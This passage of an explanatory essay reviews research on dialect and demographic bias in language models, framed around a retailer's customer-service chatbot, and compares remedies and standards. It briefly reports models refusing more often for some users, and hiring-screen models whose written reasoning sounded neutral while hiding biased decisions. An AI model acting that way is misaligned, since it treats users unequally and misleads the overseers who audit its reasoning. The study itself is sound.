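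The comparison between biographies is more convincing because only one word changed, but the choice of statistic still affects how serious the gap looks. The paper's conclusion mentions a 400% increase in the odds of refusal for Black users, but its statistical model estimates about 4.2 times the odds for the same sentence, an increase of about 320%. Across all the sentences, the odds were only about 1.6 times as high, because whether Gemma answered or refused most sentences didn't depend on who was asking.

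The study also claims that dialect users got blunter, less sanitised answers, but the average differences in tone were tiny. As an example, the paper quotes an answer saying that the politician Jesse Jackson Jr. had been "convicted of corruption charges", but according to its appendix, Qwen gave that answer to the standard-English request without a biography.

The study does help with the puzzle about names and biographies. A short, plain biography changed how often one recent model answered, so the effect doesn't require a caricature. The biography didn't make the other model refuse. But the paper's text places the biography in the standing instructions, while its sample prompts show it in the user's message. Neumann and colleagues found that this position can matter, so a company can't tell which of its own settings the result applies to.

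### Dialect without a speaker

Haq and Saldías represented each dialect with a single instruction, which they refined with a language model's help and checked against linguists' descriptions. The African American English version, as printed, includes the phrase "hit with a me a quick lil' one-sentence response". This may be a typo in the paper, but if the models received it, some of the effect could come from the garbled wording. With only one sentence per dialect, Haq and Saldías can't separate the effect of the dialect from the effect of that sentence's particular wording.

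A rule-based program has different faults. Multi-VALUE, which Harvey and colleagues used, inserts a moderately common dialect feature 60% of the time and a rare one 30% of the time, whatever the message is about. A message with room for six moderately common features will contain 3.6 of them on average, whereas a real person might use all six with a friend and none with a bank. The program also depends on how thoroughly linguists have described each dialect. Its source lists 76 features for Appalachian English but only 32 for Chicano English, which helps explain why the program left many of the Chicano English questions unchanged. Speakers had checked its output for four of the five dialects in the Rufus audit, but not for Singaporean English, one of the dialects with a significant gap.

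Artificial dialect can still reveal a fault, as it did with the missing "is", but it can't show how often the fault affects customers, because that depends on how people write to a shop.

A test with real customers would include their own vocabulary and problems. It would also show how they react to a useless answer, since they may rephrase the question, switch to more formal English or give up. The retailer could ask dialect speakers to find out whether a particular machine is under guarantee, then check what they concluded.

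Such a test needs more people because messages from different customers don't form pairs. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a gap between error rates of 10% and 14%, the retailer would need about 1,030 customers in each group, compared with about 590 pairs in the earlier example. The retailer could instead ask each volunteer to write the same request twice, once as they would to a friend and once as they would to an official. This restores the pairing, so fewer people are needed, although people who know they are in a language test may exaggerate the difference.

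### Do model judges agree with people?

A realistic test can still fail if the judge can't recognise a bad answer. Eloundou and colleagues checked GPT-4o's ratings of stereotypes against those of paid volunteers, who didn't know which answer had gone to which user. For gender, they used 50 pairs of answers. They also tried judges from other developers, including Meta's Llama 3.1 405B:

| Names compared | GPT-4o, correlation with people | GPT-4o, same direction as people | Llama 3.1 405B, correlation with people |
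|---|---|---|---|
| Women's and men's | 0.86 | 90% | 0.82 |
| Asian and white | 0.75 | 68% | 0.77 |
| Black and white | 0.67 | 74% | 0.66 |
| Hispanic and white | 0.34 | 42% | 0.69 |

The second column shows how often the judge's and the volunteers' ratings leaned in the same direction. When most ratings are close to zero, this measure makes the judge look worse than it is, because a trivial difference can reverse a rating's direction.

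Eloundou and colleagues conclude that judges from other developers didn't agree with people substantially better than GPT-4o did. Most of their results fit this conclusion, but for Hispanic names Llama's correlation was twice as high as GPT-4o's. The samples were small. If the Hispanic comparison also used about 50 pairs, the 95% interval for the correlation of 0.34 runs from about 0.07 to 0.57, while the interval for gender runs from about 0.77 to 0.92. These intervals don't overlap, so the weaker agreement on Hispanic names is unlikely to be due to chance.

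A judge that often misses a stereotype will tend to make a chatbot look fairer than it is.

Agreement between GPT-4o and people was also modest on simpler questions, with a correlation of 0.48 across all the pairs in this check. In one pair, the user had asked about the mistake in "I are to finish this". One reply explained that "are" should be "am", and the other offered two corrected sentences. GPT-4o rated the first as using simpler language with complete certainty, while 55% of people preferred the second.

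People aren't always better judges than language models. When two replies listed different software tools, GPT-4o may have identified the more technical list because it had information about the products. A high correlation with volunteers shows that a model's judgements are similar to theirs, which is what matters for condescension. But for a question about a guarantee, the retailer needs to know whether the model's judgements match the guarantee's terms.

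### Do standard benchmarks predict bias in use?

Companies often choose a model by its score on a standard benchmark. In *Bias in Language Models*, Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024) tested whether such scores predict bias in more realistic tasks. They looked at gender stereotypes about 40 occupations in seven models, three from Meta's Llama 2 family and four from Google's Flan-PaLM family.

The standard tests used short, artificial prompts. In one, the model read "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients" and had to say who "he" was. In the realistic tasks, the model wrote a profile of an imaginary user, an exercise for English learners, and a bedtime story about a child who grows up to have a certain job.

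All three standard measures ranked the middle-sized Llama 2 model as the least biased of its family. In the realistic tasks, it was the least biased in only two of nine comparisons, fewer than the three expected from picking one of the three models at random. The Flan-PaLM models showed a similar mismatch.

The study made only nine comparisons. Even if they were independent, a benchmark that picked the right model half the time would do this badly in about 9% of such studies. The study also covered only one kind of bias, in models that are now old. It is good evidence against trusting a benchmark blindly, but it doesn't show that benchmarks are useless.

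Results also differed among the realistic tasks. A model that avoids stereotypes in bedtime stories may still use them in user profiles, so a retailer can't assume that a realistic test of one task shows how the model will behave on another.

Some of the disagreement between tests comes from the formulas. If p(m) and p(f) are the shares of stories about men and women in a given job, Lum and colleagues used these two measures, among others:

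skew = average of p(m) − p(f) over all jobs

distance from parity = average of |p(m) − p(f)| over all jobs

Suppose a model describes every engineer as a man and every nurse as a woman. If a test includes equal numbers of engineers and nurses, the model's skew is 0, the best possible score, because the opposite biases cancel out. Its distance from parity is 1, the worst possible score. Both figures are correct, but only the second reflects the stereotype.

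Sorokovikova and colleagues' later comparison of exam questions with salary advice, described earlier, also found a large mismatch.

### When equal answers are wrong

In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks and found that 32 assume a fair model treats every group alike. They argue that some situations call for different treatment.

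Suppose one customer asks the washing machine retailer, "How do I book a repair?" Another writes, "I'm deaf. How do I book a repair?" The bot tells both to ring the helpline. The second customer can't use that answer, but the bot would get full marks on a paired test that only checks for differences.

The law sometimes requires businesses to treat people differently. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a clothing shop forbids its staff to wear headwear. US law requires employers to make reasonable allowance for religious practice, so the shop may refuse a baseball cap but generally not a hijab. Similarly, a US shop that bans dogs must generally still admit a blind customer's guide dog, so a bot that tells her "no dogs" misleads her about the law.

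Wang and colleagues wrote eight sets of 2,000 multiple-choice questions. In half of each set the right answer distinguishes between two groups, and in the other half it treats them the same. They used two scores:

difference awareness = correct distinctions / questions that call for a distinction

contextual awareness = correct distinctions / (correct distinctions + distinctions drawn where none was needed)

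Suppose 100 customers tell the retailer's bot that they are deaf. Fifty ask how to book a repair, where being deaf should change the answer, and fifty ask about opening hours, where it shouldn't. A bot that ignores deafness has a difference awareness of 0. A bot that adds directions to the text service every time has a difference awareness of 1, but its contextual awareness is 0.5, because only 50 of the 100 answers it changed needed to change.

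Gemma 2 9B and GPT-4o scored at least 0.95 on two popular older benchmarks, but they rarely scored above 0.75 on the new sets, where guessing would give about 0.33. More capable models had better contextual awareness but no better difference awareness. Telling a model to be unbiased usually lowered its difference awareness. For example, a model that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in a job would then answer that neither sex was.

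The models were from 2024, and none of the sets was about customer service. Half of the sets also depend on disputed value judgements, such as who should avoid wearing a war bonnet to a costume party. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, let users choose the sets that suit their purpose, and advise against averaging the scores.

A model that looks for differences between groups may also find false ones. There is some evidence for this, since prompts that encouraged models to draw distinctions raised difference awareness but lowered contextual awareness. The risk seems smaller when a bot responds to a need the customer has stated, or to a written rule, than when it guesses. The deaf customer has told the bot why a phone number is useless to her, but a bot that judged what a customer called Jamal can afford would be guessing from his name.

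A tester can allow for such cases by comparing each reply with the right answer for that customer, not just with the other reply in the pair. Sometimes one reply can suit everyone, such as telling both customers that they can book by phone or by text. The two answers are then identical again, and both are correct. This works when there are one or two exceptions to mention, but if the bot listed twenty in every reply, customers would struggle to find the one they needed.

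## What reduces the gaps, and at what cost?

A remedy has to address the source of the gap. Retraining a leasing bot doesn't help voucher holders if the landlord still refuses vouchers, and a fairer refund policy doesn't help a caller whose speech the software can't transcribe. Even a well-chosen remedy may work in one model and fail in another, and some remedies narrow a gap by making the answers worse for everyone.

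### Keeping the raters' disagreement

A company that collects ratings can change who rates the answers, what scale the raters use and how it handles their disagreements. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested all three in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*. They had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate chatbot replies to prompts about gender, then used the ratings to make seven fairly small models less toxic. Each reply had about three raters, who disagreed 85% of the time.

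Training on every rating lowered the toxicity score by 0.242, about 53% more than training on majority votes (0.158). Training only on replies that all raters agreed on lowered it by 0.039. Part of the difference could come from the amount of data, since keeping every rating provides about three times as many examples as keeping one rating per reply. But averaging the ratings also leaves one per reply, and it lowered the score nearly as much (0.229). The minority's ratings therefore seem to contain useful information.

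A five-point scale worked about 22% better than a choice between "toxic" and "not toxic". The choice of raters had a smaller effect. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower for toxicity than models trained on men's. A company that recruits a varied panel and then takes a majority vote may therefore lose much of the panel's benefit.

The study measured average toxicity, using GPT-4o mini as the judge, and didn't test whether any group of customers got better service. There is some evidence that clearer instructions to labellers help. In Sap and colleagues' experiment, pointing out that a tweet was in dialect made labellers less likely to think it could offend someone. Such an instruction could also make them overlook real abuse.

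### Rules, approved answers and a route to a person

An unfair rule is easiest to fix before anyone automates it. The retailer can list the rules its bot will apply, use its records to see whom each rule turns away, and consider whether a milder rule would do. This review can fail if the records leave out the customers the rule excludes, or if the rule's author is the only reviewer. Outside monitoring helps with the second problem. For example, the Harbor Group's consent decree required the group to report voucher denials to a fair-housing charity. The effect of such remedies is hard to measure because a company can't easily run two policies side by side.

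For legal questions, such as refund rights, a lawyer can write one answer for the bot to give word for word. The model then can't leave out the refund for some customers, but the software still has to recognise the question. Suppose the bot now answers 90% of refund questions correctly in standard English and 80% in dialect. The approved answer is always right, but the classifier recognises only 95% of the standard questions and 75% of the dialect ones. The language model handles the rest, which have the most unusual wording, and gets 40% of them right. The new success rates are:

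standard English: 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.40 = 97%

dialect: 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.40 = 85%

Both groups get better answers, but the gap between them grows from 10 points to 12. An approved answer can also go out of date, or apply a bad policy to every customer who asks.

Giving customers a quick route to an employee can correct mistakes from any source, provided the customer realises that something is wrong. Suppose the bot misleads 5% of one group and 15% of another. If half of the misled customers in each group reach an employee who corrects the mistake, the error rates fall to 2.5% and 7.5%, and the gap halves from 10 points to 5. But a customer who is wrongly told that her guarantee has expired has little reason to ask for an employee. If only a fifth of the second group's misled customers get a correction, while half of the first group's still do, the second group's error rate falls only to 12% and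 the gap is 9.5 points.

The employee also has to know the right rule and read more than the bot's summary. The retailer could test this remedy by offering the route prominently to a random half of its customers and comparing how many in each group ended up with the right answer.

### Training and steering a model

*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* tested remedies for the tendency of six open models to switch to standard English. One remedy was to fine-tune the finished models, or train them a little further, on passages that stay in one dialect. When a passage was in African American English, the fine-tuned models chose a continuation in the same dialect 6 to 12 percentage points more often than before.

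Activation steering had a larger effect, 18 to 24 points, and needed no training. A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers. The researchers took 7,000 pairs of passages, with one version in standard English and one in the dialect, and averaged the difference between their numbers to get a direction from standard English towards the dialect. While the model ran, they added some of that direction at the four layers that most affected its choice.

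Steering also made the models more consistent in judging the mood of a message, a task more relevant to a helpline that sorts complaints. Phi-4 gave both versions of a tweet the same label (positive, negative or neutral) 74% of the time before steering and 86% afterwards. Fine-tuning raised this only to 78%.

The side effects were mostly small. Scores on general knowledge and mathematics tests changed by at most 2.5 points, but Phi-3 became noticeably worse at predicting standard English. Steering also requires access to the model's internal numbers, which companies that rent a model usually don't have. Customers may not want a bot that answers in dialect. The paper cites earlier research in which Black users wanted to choose when a model used dialect.

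Developers can also train models against other biases. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* proposes "counterfactual fairness finetuning" to counter hidden prejudice against people who write in dialect. As described earlier, OpenAI's models stereotyped users based on their names much less often after reinforcement learning.

### Translating the question first

A company that can't retrain its model can have software translate the customer's message into standard English. *A Multi-Agent Framework for Mitigating Dialect Biases in Privacy Policy Question-Answering Systems* (Klisura, Bernaga Torres and colleagues, 2025) tested this on questions about privacy policies. A language model translated the question using a short description of the dialect, then answered it from a passage of the policy. It then compared the answer with the original question and could send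 the answer back for revision up to twice.

The study scored answers by F1, an accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1. With GPT-4o mini, the largest difference among six varieties of English fell from 0.093 to 0.025. The lowest score rose from 0.301 to 0.576, so the gap narrowed because answers improved. But the score for standard English also rose, from 0.394 to 0.601, which suggests that much of the benefit came from the extra instructions and checking rather than from translation.

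The check raised the average score across all the dialects tested from 0.53, after translation and a first answer, to 0.59. It changed the answer to 23% of questions. Of these changes, 63.4% corrected a mistake and 24.1% introduced one, so the check improved about 15% of all answers and made about 6% worse.

The procedure didn't help every model. When the prompts already included worked examples, it widened the largest difference for a version of DeepSeek-R1 from 0.064 to 0.073 and lowered the model's score for standard English from 0.581 to 0.533. The procedure also takes at least three calls to a model instead of one, which makes each answer slower and more expensive.

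Translating dialect questions would probably help real customers less than it helped in this experiment. A rule-based program wrote the dialect questions, and its regular changes may be easier to reverse than real dialect. The researchers also gave the model the relevant passage, whereas a helpline has to find it. In Tang and colleagues' study of retrieval, translating dialect questions did not close the gap.

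Translation can also change the meaning. In African American English, "I been paid for it", with "been" stressed, means that the speaker paid long ago. If the software turns this into "I have been paid for it", the retailer may conclude that the customer has already been refunded. The retailer could limit the damage by searching with both versions and giving the original message to the model that writes the reply. This would also partly answer the objection in *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* that translation erases the dialect instead of removing the bias against it.

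### Telling the model to be fair

The easiest remedy to apply is an extra sentence in the standing instructions. *RupeeBias* (Nair, Talaviya and colleagues, 2026) tested one on nine recent models. Its invented users were Indian computer science graduates who asked what salary to expect. Their requests differed only in the one trait each mentioned, such as the user's caste, religion or disability. The paper measured the difference between two salary estimates as a percentage of their average, so estimates of 8 and 10 would differ by 2/9, or about 22%.

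Adding "Please ensure your response is fair and unbiased" reduced the average difference in seven of the nine models for English requests. The largest reduction was in Sarvam 105B, an Indian model, from 46.8% to 34.9%. The instruction increased the difference in GLM 5.1, a Chinese model, in both English and Hinglish (a mixture of Hindi and English).

Some of these differences may come from erratic answers rather than prejudice. Across the benchmark, Sarvam's ranking of the groups was hardly consistent between wordings of the same question, so the instruction may have made its answers steadier without removing a consistent preference.

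An instruction can also work in a simple test and fail in ordinary use. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) describes tests in which models screened job applicants and were told not to discriminate. In a simple test, the models showed little bias. When the prompt also described the company's culture or asked for only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, in favour of Black and female candidates. The models' written reasoning sounded neutral and didn't reveal the bias. A helpline's prompt is also full of company details, so the retailer should test any fairness instruction inside the complete prompt.

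Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, compared instructions with real ignorance. They gave two models 65 yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan, with and without the person's race and gender. They then measured how far each answer was from the one the same model gave when it didn't have this information:

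| Instruction | Qwen 2.5 7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Don't discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Answer as if you didn't know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |

The unit is the change in the logarithm of the odds of "yes". A change of 1.34 would move a 50% chance of "yes" to 79%, and a change of 3.85 would move it to 98%. A model that was already nearly certain might not change its decision.

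The instructions reduced some of the average differences between groups, but they moved individual answers further from the answers to the blind prompts. In a scholarship decision, GPT-4.1 favoured men when given no instruction and women when told to imagine that it didn't know the applicant's gender. The blind prompts contained no fairness instruction, so the extra wording may explain part of the distance between the answers.

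### Withholding personal data

Withholding a trait is safer than asking the model to ignore it. Christian and Mazor let the models send a censored version of the case to a fresh copy of themselves. This can work well if the censoring is right, but the models often didn't use the option, and when they did, they sometimes left in "he" or "she". Ordinary software could censor the case more reliably. The retailer's system could remove the customer's name before the model writes a reply, then add the greeting afterwards.

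Other details can still reveal the missing trait. Karvonen and Marks removed the names from CVs but added membership of a college's alumni group. Models could infer race from colleges such as Morehouse, where most students are Black, and became biased. The choice of what to hide matters too: in Priyanshu and colleagues' wealth study, hiding users' finances nearly removed the price gap, but hiding other details didn't reliably reduce it and sometimes widened it. (A price limit in the request also worked well for most of the capable models.)

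Karvonen and Marks therefore tried to remove race and gender inside the model. As with steering, they found the direction that separates the model's internal numbers for two groups. They then moved every text to the midpoint along that direction. If v is the model's list of numbers at one layer, u is the direction (with length 1) and b is the midpoint, the edited list is:

v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

After the edit, every v has the same position, b, along u, so this direction no longer separates the groups. In the edited open models, the difference in interview rates usually fell below 1 percentage point and always below 2.5, even when the college was the only hint of race. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by less than 0.5% in two models, but by 1% to 3.7% in the Gemma 3 models.

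Withholding information about a trait also makes the answer worse when the trait is relevant. If the retailer removed every mention of disability, its bot would tell the deaf customer to ring the helpline.

### Levelling down

A company can close a gap without helping anyone. Suppose a bot gives wrong answers to 5% of one group and 15% of another, and the first group has 800 customers and the second 200:

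| | First group's errors | Second group's errors | Gap | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 5% | 15% | 10 points | 70 |
| Levelled down | 15% | 15% | 0 points | 150 |
| Improved | 4% | 10% | 6 points | 52 |

The second row has no gap, but 80 more customers get wrong answers and the worse-served group gains nothing. The third row still has a gap, but everyone is better off than now. A company that reports only the gap would choose the second row, so it should always report the worst-served group's error rate as well.

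*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) argues that common methods for enforcing equality can cause "levelling down", which narrows a gap by making results worse for the better-served group. In its example of cancer screening, if developers equalise the share of cancers that the system finds in each group by lowering the better-served group's share, the system will miss more cancers in that group without finding more in the other.

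A gap can close because service gets worse for one group, even if nobody intends it. In the earlier example of intent detection, the customer who wrote "my washer's packed in" got a menu, while the one who wrote in standard English got an answer. If the retailer raised the confidence threshold from 60% to 95%, both would get the menu, and a paired test would show no difference.

Fairness instructions can make a model reject many more applicants, and can also increase bias. *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions* (2025) tested Google's Gemma on university admissions decisions. Stressing that race and gender must not influence the decision seemed to reduce bias, but acceptance rates fell so far that the paper calls the model unusable. A plainer instruction not to discriminate raised the bias score by 45% and lowered the average acceptance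 rate by 25 percentage points.

Making service worse for one group can be justified if it frees a limited resource for another. If a retailer has only 100 engineer visits a week and confident customers get most of them, a fairer system must give those customers fewer. This justification doesn't apply to correct answers about a guarantee, because giving one customer a correct answer takes nothing from another.

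### What the standards ask for

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have two technical documents on bias in AI. TR 24027, from 2021, describes types of bias and ways to measure them. The second document, TS 12791, builds on it and covers treatment. It is ISO/IEC's *Treatment of unwanted bias in classification and regression machine learning tasks* (2024). Its final draft, from June 2024, requires an organisation to:

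- record who will use the system and in what conditions, for example that a speech recogniser will serve non-native speakers;
- set limits for acceptable accuracy before testing, and justify them;
- test the whole system as well as the model, and compare accuracy between groups at risk;
- tell the relevant people about any difference in accuracy and explain it;
- decide in advance when to repeat the tests.

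The draft also says that organisations should consider monitoring, human oversight and redress for people the system has harmed. It lists approved answers to foreseeable problem questions as one possible technique.

The specification, published by ISO/IEC in October 2024, covers systems that classify things or predict numbers, so it fits the retailer's intent classifier better than the model that writes its replies. For generative systems, the draft briefly recommends prompts that differ only in the group mentioned, along with benchmarks such as BBQ. A chatbot can score well on such benchmarks and still serve customers unequally. The organisation also sets its own limits, so a retailer could in principle accept a ten-point gap, justify and disclose it, and still meet these requirements.

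Schwartz and colleagues organise NIST's voluntary guidance around datasets, testing and human factors, and recommend involving the people a system affects. They warn that no practice or combination of practices cures bias, and that zero risk is impossible.

Following such documents should at least make a gap harder to overlook, but a company can document a gap without fixing it. The ISO/IEC draft warns that remedies can fail or make bias worse, and it doesn't report results from organisations that followed it. The experiments on translation, instructions and steering tested single techniques, so they can't show what following a whole standard achieves. To find out, researchers would need each customer group's error rates before and after companies adopted the standard, and the same figures from similar companies that did not.
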